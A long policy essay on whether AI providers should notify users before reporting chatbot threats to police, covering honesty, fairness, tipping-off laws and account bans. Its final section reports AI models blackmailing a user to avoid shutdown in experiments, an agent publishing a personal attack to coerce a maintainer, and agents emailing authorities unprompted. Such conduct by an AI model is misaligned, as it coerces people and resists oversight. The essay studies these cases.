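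Neither study had data on who stopped viewing the pages. A student writing an essay and a man building a bomb would each appear as one fewer page view. If most of the people who stopped were students, publicity about monitoring mainly deterred harmless reading and had little benefit.

Research on chatbot users has looked at their attitudes. Tran and colleagues (2025), whom Cheon and colleagues cite, found that users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A report to the police cannot meet the second condition, because its purpose is to identify someone. Informed consent is still possible, but it requires telling users beforehand. What people say they accept in a survey may not predict what they type when they are upset.

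A provider could measure how users react to notice by keeping its reporting policy fixed, showing randomly chosen users different wordings of the same notice, and counting how many abandon the conversation, change the subject or follow a link to a crisis service. This would isolate the effect of being told far better than any of the clinical surveys, but it would not show whether notice prevents or causes attacks. Referrals are rare and violence is rarer still, so even a very large trial would probably contain too few attacks to compare.

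## The case for telling first: honesty, fairness and the correction of mistakes

One argument for telling users first, the argument from honesty, is that silence misleads people who think they are talking in private. The argument from fairness is that nobody should suffer a harmful decision without a chance to answer it. On either argument, a provider might owe users a notice even if a trial showed that no wording changed what they did. The argument from correction is more practical, since users can often clear up mistakes that reviewers can't. A company could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, because they support different kinds of notice.

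### Honesty and the belief that a chat is private

The argument from honesty runs as follows:

1. Many users reasonably believe that what they type to a chatbot stays private.
2. The company knows that it may pass a conversation to the police, and that users would want to know this before confiding in a chatbot.
3. Someone who knowingly leaves a person with a reasonable but false belief, and gains from what the person does as a result, misleads them.
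4. Misleading people is wrong without a good reason.

The company should therefore tell users, before they confide, that it may report them.

The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that leaving someone's false belief uncorrected amounts to misleading them. Suppose a man spends weeks telling a chatbot how much he hates his brother. If the company promised him that nobody would ever read his chats, it lied. If it told him only that his chats were encrypted, which may be true but doesn't necessarily stop its staff from reading them, it misled him with a true statement. If it never mentioned who might read them, it withheld information.

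Philosophers disagree about how bad withholding information can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a common condition for lying is that the liar makes a statement, so "lies of omission" are not lies. *Lying and Omissions* (2018) allows that silence may be a lie where people can take it as a communication, and holds that deceptive omissions can be just as misleading as outright lies. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, separates withholding from deception, which he defines roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. In a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, however, the philosopher Joseph Ellin counts deliberate withholding as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion, and adds that a deliberate deceiver must want this to happen.

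By Ellin's definition, a company would be deceiving users if it left the police out of its welcome screen for fear that mentioning them would make users confide less, but not if it had never thought about the question. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened.

America's consumer protection regulator, the FTC (1983), has a test for deception that does not depend on motive. Under its policy on deceptive business practices, an omission is misleading if the missing information was needed to keep a "reasonable expectation or belief" from being misleading. The omission must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what a consumer does. Failing to disclose police reporting is probably material, since a user who knew about it might write in a notebook instead. But the FTC also says that not every omission is deceptive, even when consumers would benefit from the information. The argument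 therefore depends heavily on whether users expect privacy and whether that expectation is reasonable.

There is good evidence that many users don't expect privacy. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users how far they agreed that their chats with such bots would stay private. The average answer was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. If users already suspect that outsiders will see their chats, a company's silence can hardly mislead them.

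This is the strongest objection to the argument from honesty, but it is not decisive. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6. If they roughly followed a bell curve, more than a third of users would have been on the trusting side of neutral. And users who doubt that chats are private may be thinking of advertisers or hackers rather than the police. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, only 25% of respondents realised that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review or disclose them. People who don't know that the authorities can demand a chat are unlikely to have guessed that a company might hand it over without being asked.

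DuckDuckGo is a search company that competes on privacy, so it has an interest in these results. It ran the survey itself in June 2026, with 1,944 American adults from an online panel, and reported the answers unweighted, according to PPC Land (2026). The exact percentages deserve some caution, but a large minority of users probably hold the false belief that the argument requires.

Few users read the policies that companies publish, which weakens the defence a company could offer that users who didn't read its policy have only themselves to blame. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice*. On average, respondents scored 2.38 out of 5 on whether they reviewed privacy policies or terms of service and 2.30 on whether they felt well informed before starting. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, and their participants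 were younger and better educated than the country as a whole, so the figures may not hold for the general public.

The FTC considers the "net impression" that a company creates. It recognises that reasonable consumers often don't read everything, and warns that fine print may not correct a misleading impression. By that standard, one clause in a long policy would do little to correct an advertisement that presented a chatbot as a confidant, although a company that had never encouraged such trust would have less to correct. Public remarks also contribute to the impression. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it referred some chats to the police, Futurism thought this seemed to contradict Sam Altman's recent call for users to have privacy like that of a "therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". That call implied that users didn't have such privacy yet, but someone who only half heard it could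 easily have taken it as reassurance.

A notice that users actually saw might make reports more acceptable to them, though probably not by much. Tran and colleagues also asked each participant to rate how appropriate it was for somebody to share their ChatGPT conversations in 30 short scenarios. Ratings were about four points lower out of 100 when the user had not been informed than when the user had given consent. Ratings were about as high when the user had only been informed as when the user had consented, which matters because a company can hardly ask a suspect to agree to a report. But the average rating across all scenarios was only 37.6, and people were no more accepting when the recipient was a government agency or the purpose was fighting terrorism. No scenario described a report about a threat that the participant had made.

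The argument from honesty therefore supports a standing notice that users will see, such as a short screen at sign-up, and perhaps a reminder when a conversation turns to violence. It gives much weaker support to prior notice of a particular report. An employee who has agreed to unannounced drug tests isn't deceived when a tester arrives without warning. Similarly, a company could tell users at the start, "We may report serious threats to the police, and we may not tell you first." If a reviewer then called the police without telling the user, the company would be withholding a fact, but the user would have no reason to assume from its silence that no report was being made.

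### Fairness and the chance to answer

Lawyers call the principle behind the second argument *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". In 1723, after Cambridge University had stripped the scholar Richard Bentley of his degrees without a hearing, an English judge remarked that even God had let Adam make his defence before passing sentence. Applied to a report, the argument is:

1. A report can seriously harm the person it concerns, for example through an armed search or an arrest.
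2. The decision to report depends on a reading of the person's words that they might dispute.
3. Anyone who makes a harmful and disputable decision about a person should let them answer first.

So a company should give users a chance to respond before it reports them.

The argument from fairness is that people are owed a say in what happens to them. A man may reasonably resent that nobody asked for his explanation, even if it would have changed nothing. A hearing may also produce a better decision, but that benefit is part of the argument from correction.

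The hearing can be a brief conversation. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a public school must normally tell a student what he is accused of, and listen to his side, before suspending him for up to ten days. If the student poses a continuing danger, the school can remove him at once and hear him as soon as practical afterwards. Constitutional rules like this one bind public bodies, not private companies, so they can only serve as a model.

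A critic would answer that a report is just a tip. A woman who hears her neighbour threatening his wife doesn't have to ask for his side before she calls the police. Officers will hear it, and so will a court if the case goes further. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), on the site of a University of Minnesota law journal, supports mandatory reporting partly because experts rather than providers would screen harmful content. If the police are better at judging threats, perhaps they should also be the ones to hear the user's side.

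A provider does much more than the neighbour, though. It uses software to search private conversations, applies its own criteria and chooses what the police will see. OpenAI refers enough users to have a regular procedure, and could add a step for telling the user first. The user's chance to be heard by the police may also come too late to spare them the worst of the experience. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap*, OpenAI itself is concerned about police turning up to investigate individuals.

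The company may also have a stake in the outcome. In the San Francisco and South Korean cases, Anthropic reported threats against its own chief executive and headquarters. Like any target of a threat, it had every right to call the police. But a reviewer whose colleagues are the possible victims is poorly placed to judge calmly whether a customer was joking. That makes it more important for someone to hear the customer's side.

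These replies show that the company has a duty of fairness, but not that it must always fulfil that duty before it reports. Courts face the same problem, and under a long-standing exception a judge can make an urgent temporary order *ex parte*, after hearing only one side, when waiting for the other side would allow the harm to happen. Courts often make emergency protection orders in domestic violence cases this way, because a warning could provoke the attack the order is meant to prevent.

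The law imposes conditions on acting without notice. A good example is Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers temporary restraining orders in American federal courts.

| Condition | Restraining order without notice | Company's report to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge with no stake in the dispute | The company's staff |
| Evidence of urgency | Specific facts in a sworn statement, showing immediate and irreparable harm | A good-faith belief, under the emergency exception |
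| Reasons for not giving notice | The applicant's lawyer must put them in writing | No published duty to record any |
| Duration | Normally 14 days at most, with one extension of the same length unless the other side agrees to more | No limit |
| Later hearing | At the earliest possible time | None promised by the company |
| Reversal | The judge can dissolve the order | The company can send a correction but can't take the report back |

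A company that relies on urgency to justify its silence is using this exception without accepting its conditions. It could meet several of them with little effort. It could record its reasons for silence, as British doctors must, and set a date to reconsider. Once the danger had passed, someone who had not made the original decision could tell the user about the report and invite a reply. If the reply revealed a mistake, the company could send the police a correction.

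Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies notify users after reporting them. Under their proposal, a company could delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or breach a legal duty of confidentiality, but the company should record its reasons. They also note that patients covered by HIPAA can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their health information, including those made to prevent a serious threat. A similar right would at least help users who suspected a report and thought to ask.

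Only the state could provide something close to a full hearing. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review a referred conversation before prosecutors can use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. The judge might ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user had done anything beyond typing, such as preparing an attack. The proposal is modelled on American limits on using addiction treatment records against patients. It would protect someone like the Florida woman from conviction on her chat alone better than any message from Anthropic could, but it would not stop deputies from coming to her door.

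### Asking the user, and what a mistake costs

One argument for asking users before reporting them is that their answers should help reviewers make fewer mistakes. Jokes, fiction, diary entries and angry venting can look like threats. The user often knows what would settle the matter, and a reviewer can ask within minutes.

Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI providers lack the context to determine when a threat is real. Sometimes the user can supply that context, as when a novelist explains that a massacre is a scene in a novel. In other cases, only the police may have it. They may have visited the user's home before, and a user who is planning an attack won't mention that. In such a case, the missing context is a reason to call the police sooner.

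One objection is that a would-be killer could give the same innocent explanations as the San Francisco and Florida users, and reviewers have reason to be wary. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* reports that within days of the San Francisco messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

Asking users to explain themselves can help even if it doesn't sort them perfectly, as long as innocent users convince the reviewer more often than dangerous ones do. How much it helps depends on the base rate, the share of reviewed users who are dangerous. That share is probably low, because companies search so many conversations.

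In an example with invented numbers, reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations, and 20 of the users are dangerous. The reviewers refer 80% of the dangerous users and mistakenly refer 3% of the other 980.

- Correct referrals: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- Mistaken referrals: 980 × 0.03 ≈ 29

The reviewers correctly clear 97% of innocent users, but almost two-thirds of the people they refer are innocent because innocent users far outnumber guilty ones.

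Now suppose the reviewers first ask each of these 45 people for an explanation, then clear 60% of the innocent ones and wrongly clear 10% of the dangerous ones. About 14 dangerous users and 12 innocent ones remain, so more than half of the referrals are correct. Before rounding, asking spares 17.6 innocent people and lets 1.6 dangerous people go unreported, or one for every 11 spared.

The trade looks much worse if dangerous users are good at explaining themselves.

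| What the reviewers do | Dangerous users referred | Innocent users referred | Share of referrals that are correct | Innocent users spared per dangerous user missed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer without asking | 16 | 29 | 35% | – |
| Ask, and clear 10% of the dangerous | 14 | 12 | 55% | 11 |
| Ask, and clear 40% of the dangerous | 10 | 12 | 45% | 2.8 |
| Ask, and clear 60% of the dangerous | 6 | 12 | 35% | 1.8 |

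In each row where the reviewers ask, they clear 60% of the innocent users. In the last row, dangerous users are exactly as convincing as innocent ones, so the reviewers clear 60% of them too, and the share of correct referrals is the same as if they had not asked. They would have done just as well by discarding 60% of their referrals at random. So if dangerous users can give equally convincing explanations, the objection succeeds and asking is useless as a test.

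Whether 11 to one is a good trade depends on what happens when dangerous users go unreported. Not every dangerous user attacks anyone, and a report doesn't always stop those who do. Many people would accept 11 needless police visits to prevent one killing, but the number of visits for each attack prevented could be much higher. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 20 dangerous users would attack and that a report would stop half of those attacks. Asking would then spare about 440 innocent people for each additional attack. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it, and would disagree more if the mistaken reports usually ended with a short telephone call instead of an armed search.

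Nobody outside the companies can replace these numbers with real ones. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Theodore Christakis, who found that the criteria, volumes and error rates of such reports were largely undisclosed. The published cases can't be used to estimate an error rate either. Several reported users denied any real intention. One of the people OpenAI reported in Florida did plead guilty to making a written threat, but his plea doesn't prove that he would have carried it out.

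Replies would also be less clear-cut than the example suggests. Some innocent users would be asleep, and a reviewer who took silence for guilt would report them anyway. Others would be furious. The South Korean man was already swearing at Claude, and a formal question about bombs might have made him swear more. But some dangerous users would not try to hide their anger, and their replies might give a hesitant reviewer good reason to call the police.

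Instead of asking the user, a second reviewer could read the rest of the conversation, which may already contain, for example, a novelist's earlier chapters. If that cleared most of the innocent users, asking would add little. Asking is most useful when the rest of the conversation doesn't help and the user could provide something checkable, such as a draft or proof that someone else was using the account.

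A company might have the chatbot casually ask, "Is this for a story?", to avoid alerting the user. This could correct some mistakes, but it would be dishonest, since the user would take an investigator's question for ordinary conversation. It would also be unfair, because people can't properly defend themselves if they don't know that anyone has accused them, and a sarcastic "no, I'm serious" could end up in a police file. To ask honestly, the chatbot would need to explain that staff are reviewing the conversation and may pass on the reply. But that explanation would also warn a dangerous user, so this is where the three arguments for telling first conflict most directly with safety.

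### Whether being told could lead someone to stop

A more hopeful argument is that the warning itself could protect people. A man who learns that somebody has read his threats may realise how serious they sound, drop his plan or ask for help. If this happened often, telling users first would make people safer, and a company would not have to choose between openness and safety.

For the warning to prevent an attack, the user would have to read it, believe it, and be unsure enough of his plan to change his mind. Learning that he had been discovered would have to discourage him rather than convince him that he must act that night. Help would also have to be available when he looked for it, from someone he was willing to talk to. These conditions seem most likely to hold for a person frightened by his own thoughts, and least likely for one who has chosen a date and expects to die in the attack.

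None of the chatbot cases tests this properly. The closest is Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI closed the attacker's account and the attacker opened another. We can learn little from it about what a better message might achieve, because a ban isn't a clear warning and this one came with no known offer of help. But it shows that a user can continue elsewhere after being discovered, and a company that looked only at the original account could mistake this for success.

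Mentioning the police might discourage people from seeking help. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which fear of coercive intervention led people to conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians. A suicidal user who reads that officers may come could close the chat and tell no one. A message about a crisis line would probably help that user more if the company could truthfully add that it does not send such conversations to the police.

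A user also has more reason to stop if the company warns him when he first talks about violence, because he can still avoid a report by calming down. Once the company has made a final decision to report him, calming down won't prevent the report, and learning of it may only leave him with less to lose. Cheon and colleagues suggest handling most concerns short of an imminent, identifiable risk through warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling, which would leave the police for cases where these are unlikely to be enough.

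## The case against telling first: tipping off, flight and lost evidence

A warning could lead some users to drop their plans, but others might attack sooner, run away, destroy evidence, hurt someone they blame for the report, or learn how to avoid detection. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users only once the danger has passed, partly because an earlier notice "could defeat the purpose of referral". How often it would do so depends on which of these things a user could do before the police arrive.

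### What a warned user could do with the time

A user who is warned can attack early only if he has a weapon, a way to reach the target and enough time before anyone steps in. The San Francisco man claimed to have a rifle and named his target, and the police heard nothing for almost four days. If he had meant what he wrote, a message from Anthropic on the first evening would have given him the whole weekend to act. The South Korean man threatened to travel to California or send explosives there as cargo. Anthropic was his target, and he could hardly have done either before it alerted its own guards. A man threatening a wife who lives ten minutes away would need far less time, and warning him could be deadly.

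The critical period ends when somebody protects the target, which may be well before an arrest. A company could therefore call the police first and tell the user once officers have reached the person in danger. This works badly when the police are slow or don't know whom to protect, as may happen when a report crosses a border or the user hasn't named anyone.

Nobody has measured how often warning someone about a report leads them to attack sooner. According to Mother Jones (2026), there have been only a few attacks by people who used chatbots to plan violence, and no published account describes a company telling such a person about a report in advance. A warning could plausibly prompt an earlier attack, especially by someone who expects to die in it and loses nothing by starting early, but a reviewer would be guessing at the size of the risk.

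Running away takes money, somewhere to go and a reason to leave. Three weeks after the San Francisco man's message, the police had neither arrested nor charged him, so he would have had little reason to flee. The provider's records also survive if a user flees. Korean investigators used an IP address to find the right flat, although such records only show where a user has been. A missing user is an inconvenience if officers only want to ask some questions, but a much bigger problem if he has taken a gun with him.

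The chat itself is the easiest evidence to protect. Once a reviewer has read a conversation, the company can keep a copy even if the user deletes the original. The police can also ask the company to keep more data. Anthropic explains that an American agency can ask it to preserve data for 90 days, and that this request does not by itself require it to disclose anything. When the message is the alleged offence, as in the Florida case, deleting the chat may destroy nothing that a prosecutor needs.

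A warned user can destroy or hide evidence that the provider doesn't hold, such as a rifle, a notebook, a phone or messages to a friend. He can wipe a phone in minutes and drive a gun to a river in an hour. If he throws the gun in, the prosecution loses evidence but the danger also falls, so this loss often matters more for punishing him than for stopping him. But if he hides the gun, officers may find no grounds to hold him and leave, as the Berkeley officers did with Poddar, and he can fetch it later.

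The case against warning users first is clearest for images of child abuse. A suspect's hard drive may contain the only clue to a child's identity, and a suspect who has been warned can erase it before the police arrive. OpenAI seems to accept some of this risk with its new warnings in ChatGPT, since a user who loses access for 24 hours after asking for such material has a day to erase his drives.

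A user can retaliate with little preparation if he knows where to find the person he blames. Hoodline (2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a woman, called Doe in the court papers, who says a ChatGPT user stalked her. In November 2025 she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse, with copies to the San Francisco police and the FBI. She alleges that the company acknowledged it but did not follow up. If OpenAI had then told the user it was about to report him, he could easily have guessed who had complained. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that he was later found incompetent to stand trial, and that a procedural error then led to his release. Her lawyer says he has threatened her since.

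Fear of retaliation is a reason to delay notice, but it is sometimes also a reason to give it. Most of these reports have no informant, because software found the message, but the user may not realise this. If officers turn up at his door without explanation, he may decide that his wife or his flatmate called them. A notice saying that the company's own systems flagged the chat could protect the person he would otherwise suspect, provided it comes after the police have made sure that person is safe.

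Notifying users can also teach them how to avoid detection. A user who learns which message alarmed a reviewer can phrase the next one differently, open an account under another name, or switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where no company reads his messages. He can also post the notice online for others to study. Silence also lets a company watch someone for longer. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The Journal reported that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it took to the police. If Anthropic had notified them at the first sign of trouble, some would presumably have gone quiet, and the company would have been less likely to notice them getting worse.

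This danger continues after the emergency, so it counts against later notice too. If it were decisive, a company could never tell anyone about a report. But a company can tell the user what it sent, and to whom, without explaining how its software works. Anyone who reads the news has also been able to learn the main lesson since at least September, which is that typing death threats into a chatbot is risky.

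### The laws on tipping off and delayed notice

Some laws forbid people to warn a suspect, mostly in banking. Section 333A of Britain's *Proceeds of Crime Act* (2002) makes it an offence to reveal that someone has reported suspected money laundering, or that the authorities are conducting or considering a money-laundering investigation. The offence applies only if the person got the information through a business in the "regulated sector", which includes banks and accountants, and if revealing it is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

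Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, a law firm's commentary, describes *R v Osmond* (2026) as the Court of Appeal's first decision on the scope of the part of the tipping-off offence that covers investigations. It says the decision confirms the offence's broad reach. But The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* explains that the offence applies only to the regulated sector. A separate offence of prejudicing an investigation applies to other people, but it concerns investigations into matters such as money laundering and the confiscation of criminal property. A chatbot company that reports a threat to shoot somebody would normally fall outside both offences.

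British law also makes an exception that lets a lawyer tell her own client about a laundering report if she is trying to dissuade him from committing an offence. This supports the hope that a warning might stop a crime, since Parliament evidently thought that an early warning from the right person could sometimes do more good than harm. But the exception relies on a professional who knows the client and has duties of her own, so it is a poor fit for an automated message to a stranger.

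American banks face a stricter rule. Under section 5318(g)(2) of Title 31 of the US Code, a bank that has filed a suspicious activity report may not tell anyone involved in the transaction, or disclose anything that would reveal the report. Unlike the British offence, the ban applies even when telling the customer is unlikely to harm an investigation, and it has no end date. The Treasury has defended the secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could help a suspect frustrate an investigation, make banks reluctant to file, and endanger the staff who filed.

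Those reasons apply only partly to chatbots. Investigators may follow a launderer's payments for months, and a launderer who finds out can move the money in minutes. A report of threatened violence usually leads to a visit from the authorities within days, so the user soon learns of the report anyway. Legislators could require chatbot companies to file reports as banks do without requiring them to keep those reports secret permanently.

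The American rule on delaying notice of a data demand gives a fuller list of reasons. It is section 2705 of Title 18, which appears on govinfo, the US government's archive of official documents. When an agency demands certain records and would otherwise have to notify the customer, it may delay the notice for up to 90 days at a time. A court may also order a provider not to reveal a warrant, subpoena or court order, for as long as the court thinks appropriate. Both powers require reason to believe that notice would have one of five results:

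- danger to someone's life or physical safety
- flight from prosecution
- destruction of evidence or tampering with it
- intimidation of potential witnesses
- other serious harm to an investigation, or undue delay to a trial

The first four closely match the dangers of an early attack, flight, lost evidence and retaliation. The fifth is broad, but it refers to a particular investigation or trial, so a general worry that criminals might learn how a company's software works would not obviously qualify.

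Secrecy under this part of the rule needs a stated reason. When the agency's own delay runs out, the agency must send the customer a copy of the demand, describe the nature of the inquiry, give the date on which it requested or received the information, and identify who authorised the delay.

None of this applies to a report that a company makes unprompted, because no agency has demanded anything. It can apply later, if the police return with a warrant for the rest of the account and a court orders the company not to disclose the warrant. It is less clear whether the company could still tell the user about its own earlier report, since the user might then guess that there was a warrant.

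A federal statute, also on govinfo, makes it a crime to warn someone of an authorised search or seizure in order to prevent it. *Providing Notice of Electronic Surveillance*, an archived page from a U.S. Department of Justice manual, describes a similar crime of warning someone about surveillance, punishable by up to five years in prison. Both crimes depend on motive. An employee who tells a friend to clear out his flat before the FBI arrives is trying to thwart the search, while a reviewer who asks a user whether the massacre he described is a scene from a novel is not.

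The U.S. Department of Justice, defending searches that agents keep secret for a time, wrote that agents give immediate notice "in the vast majority of cases". Its example of an exception is a heroin shipment that investigators want to seize without revealing that they are watching the dealers. "Immediate" here means when agents carry out the search, not before. Normal police practice therefore supports telling people soon after the authorities have acted, but doesn't support telling them beforehand.

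British terrorism law comes closest to a ban on tipping off that could cover a chatbot company. Under section 39 of the Terrorism Act 2000, it can be an offence to disclose something likely to prejudice a terrorist investigation if the person disclosing it knows or has reasonable cause to suspect that the police are conducting or planning one. The section also protects investigations that result from certain reports about terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence.

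| Law | Whom it binds | Effect on a company that reports threatened violence |
|---|---|---|
| UK Proceeds of Crime Act, section 333A | People in the regulated sector | Normally none |
| 31 USC 5318(g)(2) | US financial institutions and their staff | None |
| 18 USC 2705 | US agencies, and providers under a court order | None, unless the authorities later demand data |
| US crime of warning about a search | Anyone who gives notice in order to prevent the search | None if the company has another purpose |
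| UK Terrorism Act, section 39 | Anyone | May forbid notice if the threat is terrorist |

Other laws could matter too, and general offences of obstructing justice could apply to a deliberate tip-off in either country. But a company that stays silent about an ordinary threat usually does so by choice, and it should be able to give its own reasons.

### Parents and child-protection referrals

Telling first is harder to justify in child protection, because the person under suspicion may live with the possible victim. Under English guidance, a teacher or nurse who plans to refer a family to children's services should still normally discuss it with the parents first, and seek their agreement where possible, unless doing so would put the child at greater risk.

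Many referrals lead to help for the family or to no further action, which partly explains this approach. A parent may be able to account for a bruise, or may accept help more readily from someone who has been frank. Parents can often work out who made a referral, and a teacher who made it without telling them will find it harder to work with them afterwards.

The usual exceptions show where this reasoning fails. Professionals should generally not warn the family if they suspect sexual abuse at home, because a parent could frighten the child into silence. The same applies when a parent may be inventing or causing a child's illness, since the parent could make the child ill again to prove the doctors wrong. In a suspected forced marriage, relatives might take the girl abroad within days if warned. In all these cases the suspect controls the victim, whose account may be most of the evidence.

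The severity of suspected abuse does not determine whether telling the parent would put anyone at risk. If doctors suspect a severe beating but the child is safe on a hospital ward, telling the father about the referral may endanger nobody. A lesser suspicion could justify silence if the child has to go home with him that evening. An AI company that withheld notice from everyone it reported, because all of them had made serious threats, would be failing to consider whether telling each person would endanger anyone.

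The company would also usually know much less than the doctors about where the possible victim was. A professional who is unsure can ring children's services and ask whether to speak to the parents. When a company makes a report, it could likewise ask the police whether telling the user would put anyone at risk and, if so, when it would become safe. Officers may have a motive to prefer silence, since a user who knows nothing is easier to investigate, so the company could ask for a reason for any delay and a date when it would end, much as a court does when it delays notice of a data demand.

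A notice can also reach the wrong person. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to stab her stepfather because he beats her. If OpenAI deactivates her account for this and he holds the linked parent account, the alert goes to him, though she may be the one in greater need of protection. A reviewer would have to read enough of the conversation to see this before OpenAI notified anyone.

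### What an account ban gives away

Companies often alert users by closing their accounts. In the San Francisco case, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "We banned this account, consistent with our standard practice," and that the company had referred the case to law enforcement, according to Freedom Bunker.

Account bans are the weak point in the argument for silence. If it is too dangerous to tell a man about a report because he might fetch his rifle, it is also dangerous to close his account an hour after he threatens someone. The ban may lead him to hurry, hide evidence or look for whoever reported him. A company that bans him first and says nothing about the report takes on much of the risk of prior notice without its main benefit, which is the chance to ask him what he meant.

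A defender of the practice could reply that a ban without an explanation reveals much less than a notice, because bans are common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day. Anthropic has not published how many threats it reports. If it made about as many reports as OpenAI, at 200 a quarter, roughly one ban in 3,600 would come with a report, and most banned users would be right to assume that they had not been reported to the police.

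But the total includes bans for any breach of Anthropic's terms, even using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. A user banned straight after threatening to kill someone knows he made the threat, so he has more reason than most banned users to expect a report to the police. If, hypothetically, the company reported one in ten of the people it bans in these circumstances, he would be 360 times as likely to be reported as the average banned user. The other bans therefore do least to conceal a report in the cases where secrecy matters most.

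Even if a user suspects that the police are coming, not telling him about the report leaves him uncertain, and he may wait or spend the evening on an appeal. A notice that the company is contacting the police removes that doubt.

Money-laundering law can also leave a customer with a blocked account and no explanation. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes a client that was holding funds for a journalist whose relatives were subject to a large unpaid confiscation order. The client suspected that the funds were the proceeds of crime and could not release them without the National Crime Agency's consent. It also could not tell her why, because that might have been tipping off. She threatened to use her media contacts to embarrass the client. Anyone in her position might guess that there was an investigation, but the client still had good reason not to confirm it. AI companies can fairly cite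 this precedent, although they would be choosing to stay silent, whereas Osborne Clarke's client had to.

Vague notices harm innocent users. No AI Lockout, a campaign site started by the family of a banned Claude subscriber, reproduces a notice that the family says pointed to a policy "but not to a specific act". The site gives only the family's side. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, and in the second half of 2025 it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The low rate may mean that most of the bans were right, or that people argue badly against an accusation they haven't seen. An unexplained ban may also be unlawful in Europe, if the Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons covers chatbots.

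Banning a user without reporting them can be worse than either telling the user nothing or giving them notice before a report. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that the company had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Her letter does not give the date the second account was created, and it may have existed before the ban. Either way, the ban gave the attacker a hint of OpenAI's concern without alerting the police.

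Doe's lawsuit describes a similar imbalance. According to Hoodline, her lawyers allege that OpenAI deactivated the accused stalker's account in August 2025, that human reviewers then restored it, and that nobody warned his potential targets. If so, these actions gave him, but not Doe, reason to think that the company was worried about him and then that it no longer was, about three months before she sent her notice of abuse.

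A company that fears tipping off a user could leave the account open until the police have acted. The Florida woman could apparently still write to Claude after her first threat, since Tom's Hardware reports that she allegedly mentioned a new gun in a message the next day. Her continued access may have helped investigators, but it also let her add to the case against herself, possibly while reviewers were already reading her messages. If a user was planning an attack, the chatbot could refuse to help with it and otherwise keep working as normal. The refusal would reveal little, because chatbots routinely refuse dangerous requests.

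The timing of a ban should therefore depend on whether the company has decided to tell the user about the report. If a reviewer concludes that he must not find out, she should not normally close his account before the police have reached him or his target. If she thinks it is safe to close the account, he will learn much of the truth from the closure anyway, so she has less reason to avoid telling him which messages led to it and asking him to explain them.

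## What the AI itself may say: warnings, threats and promises

A user whose account is closed can only infer that he may have been reported, but a chatbot that is still talking to him can address the subject directly. It could warn him, threaten him or promise to keep his secret. Whether any of these would be wise depends partly on whether the statement would be true, and a chatbot usually has less information about reports than its user might assume.

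### Four things a chatbot could tell a user

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to burn down his landlord's house. The chatbot could reply with any of these sentences.

| Statement | What has to be true | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "This may be reviewed and reported." | Staff can read the chat and may pass it on | To let him decide what else to say |
| "I am reporting you." | The AI itself is contacting the authorities | To tell him about a particular report |
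| "Stop or I will report you." | The AI can report him and will if he continues; he will also take it to mean that nobody will if he stops | To change what he does |
| "I will not report you." | The AI won't; he will also take it to mean that nobody else will | To calm him, or keep him talking |

An ordinary chatbot can usually say "This may be reviewed and reported" truthfully, because it only needs to know that the company has such a process. The word "may" matters because the company might not report every case. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to AI companies about gun violence. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* notes their complaint that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. If that is right, a ChatGPT warning that such a user "will" be reported would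 be an overstatement.

The word "may" can also mislead. If a reviewer has already decided to call the police, the warning is still true in a narrow sense, but it suggests that the decision is still open. The man might spend the evening toning down his messages because he thinks this could still help him.

"I am reporting you" is false when a chatbot that can't contact anyone says it, and it can be false even when the speaker is an agent with an email account. Claudius, the vending-machine agent, drafted an email to the FBI that never reached it, and the police in Philadelphia treated another model's tip as spam. "I have sent an email to the police" claims less than "I have reported you", but it is still false if a filter has held the email back.

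"Stop or I will report you" is a threat that also implies a promise not to report the user if he stops. If he drops the subject at once, and a reviewer then reads what he had already written and calls the police, he will feel cheated, with some reason. For images of child abuse, the promise would be false, because an American company has to report them whatever the user does next.

The threat also looks a lot like blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the previous year in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. It also describes an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained open-source software rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind.

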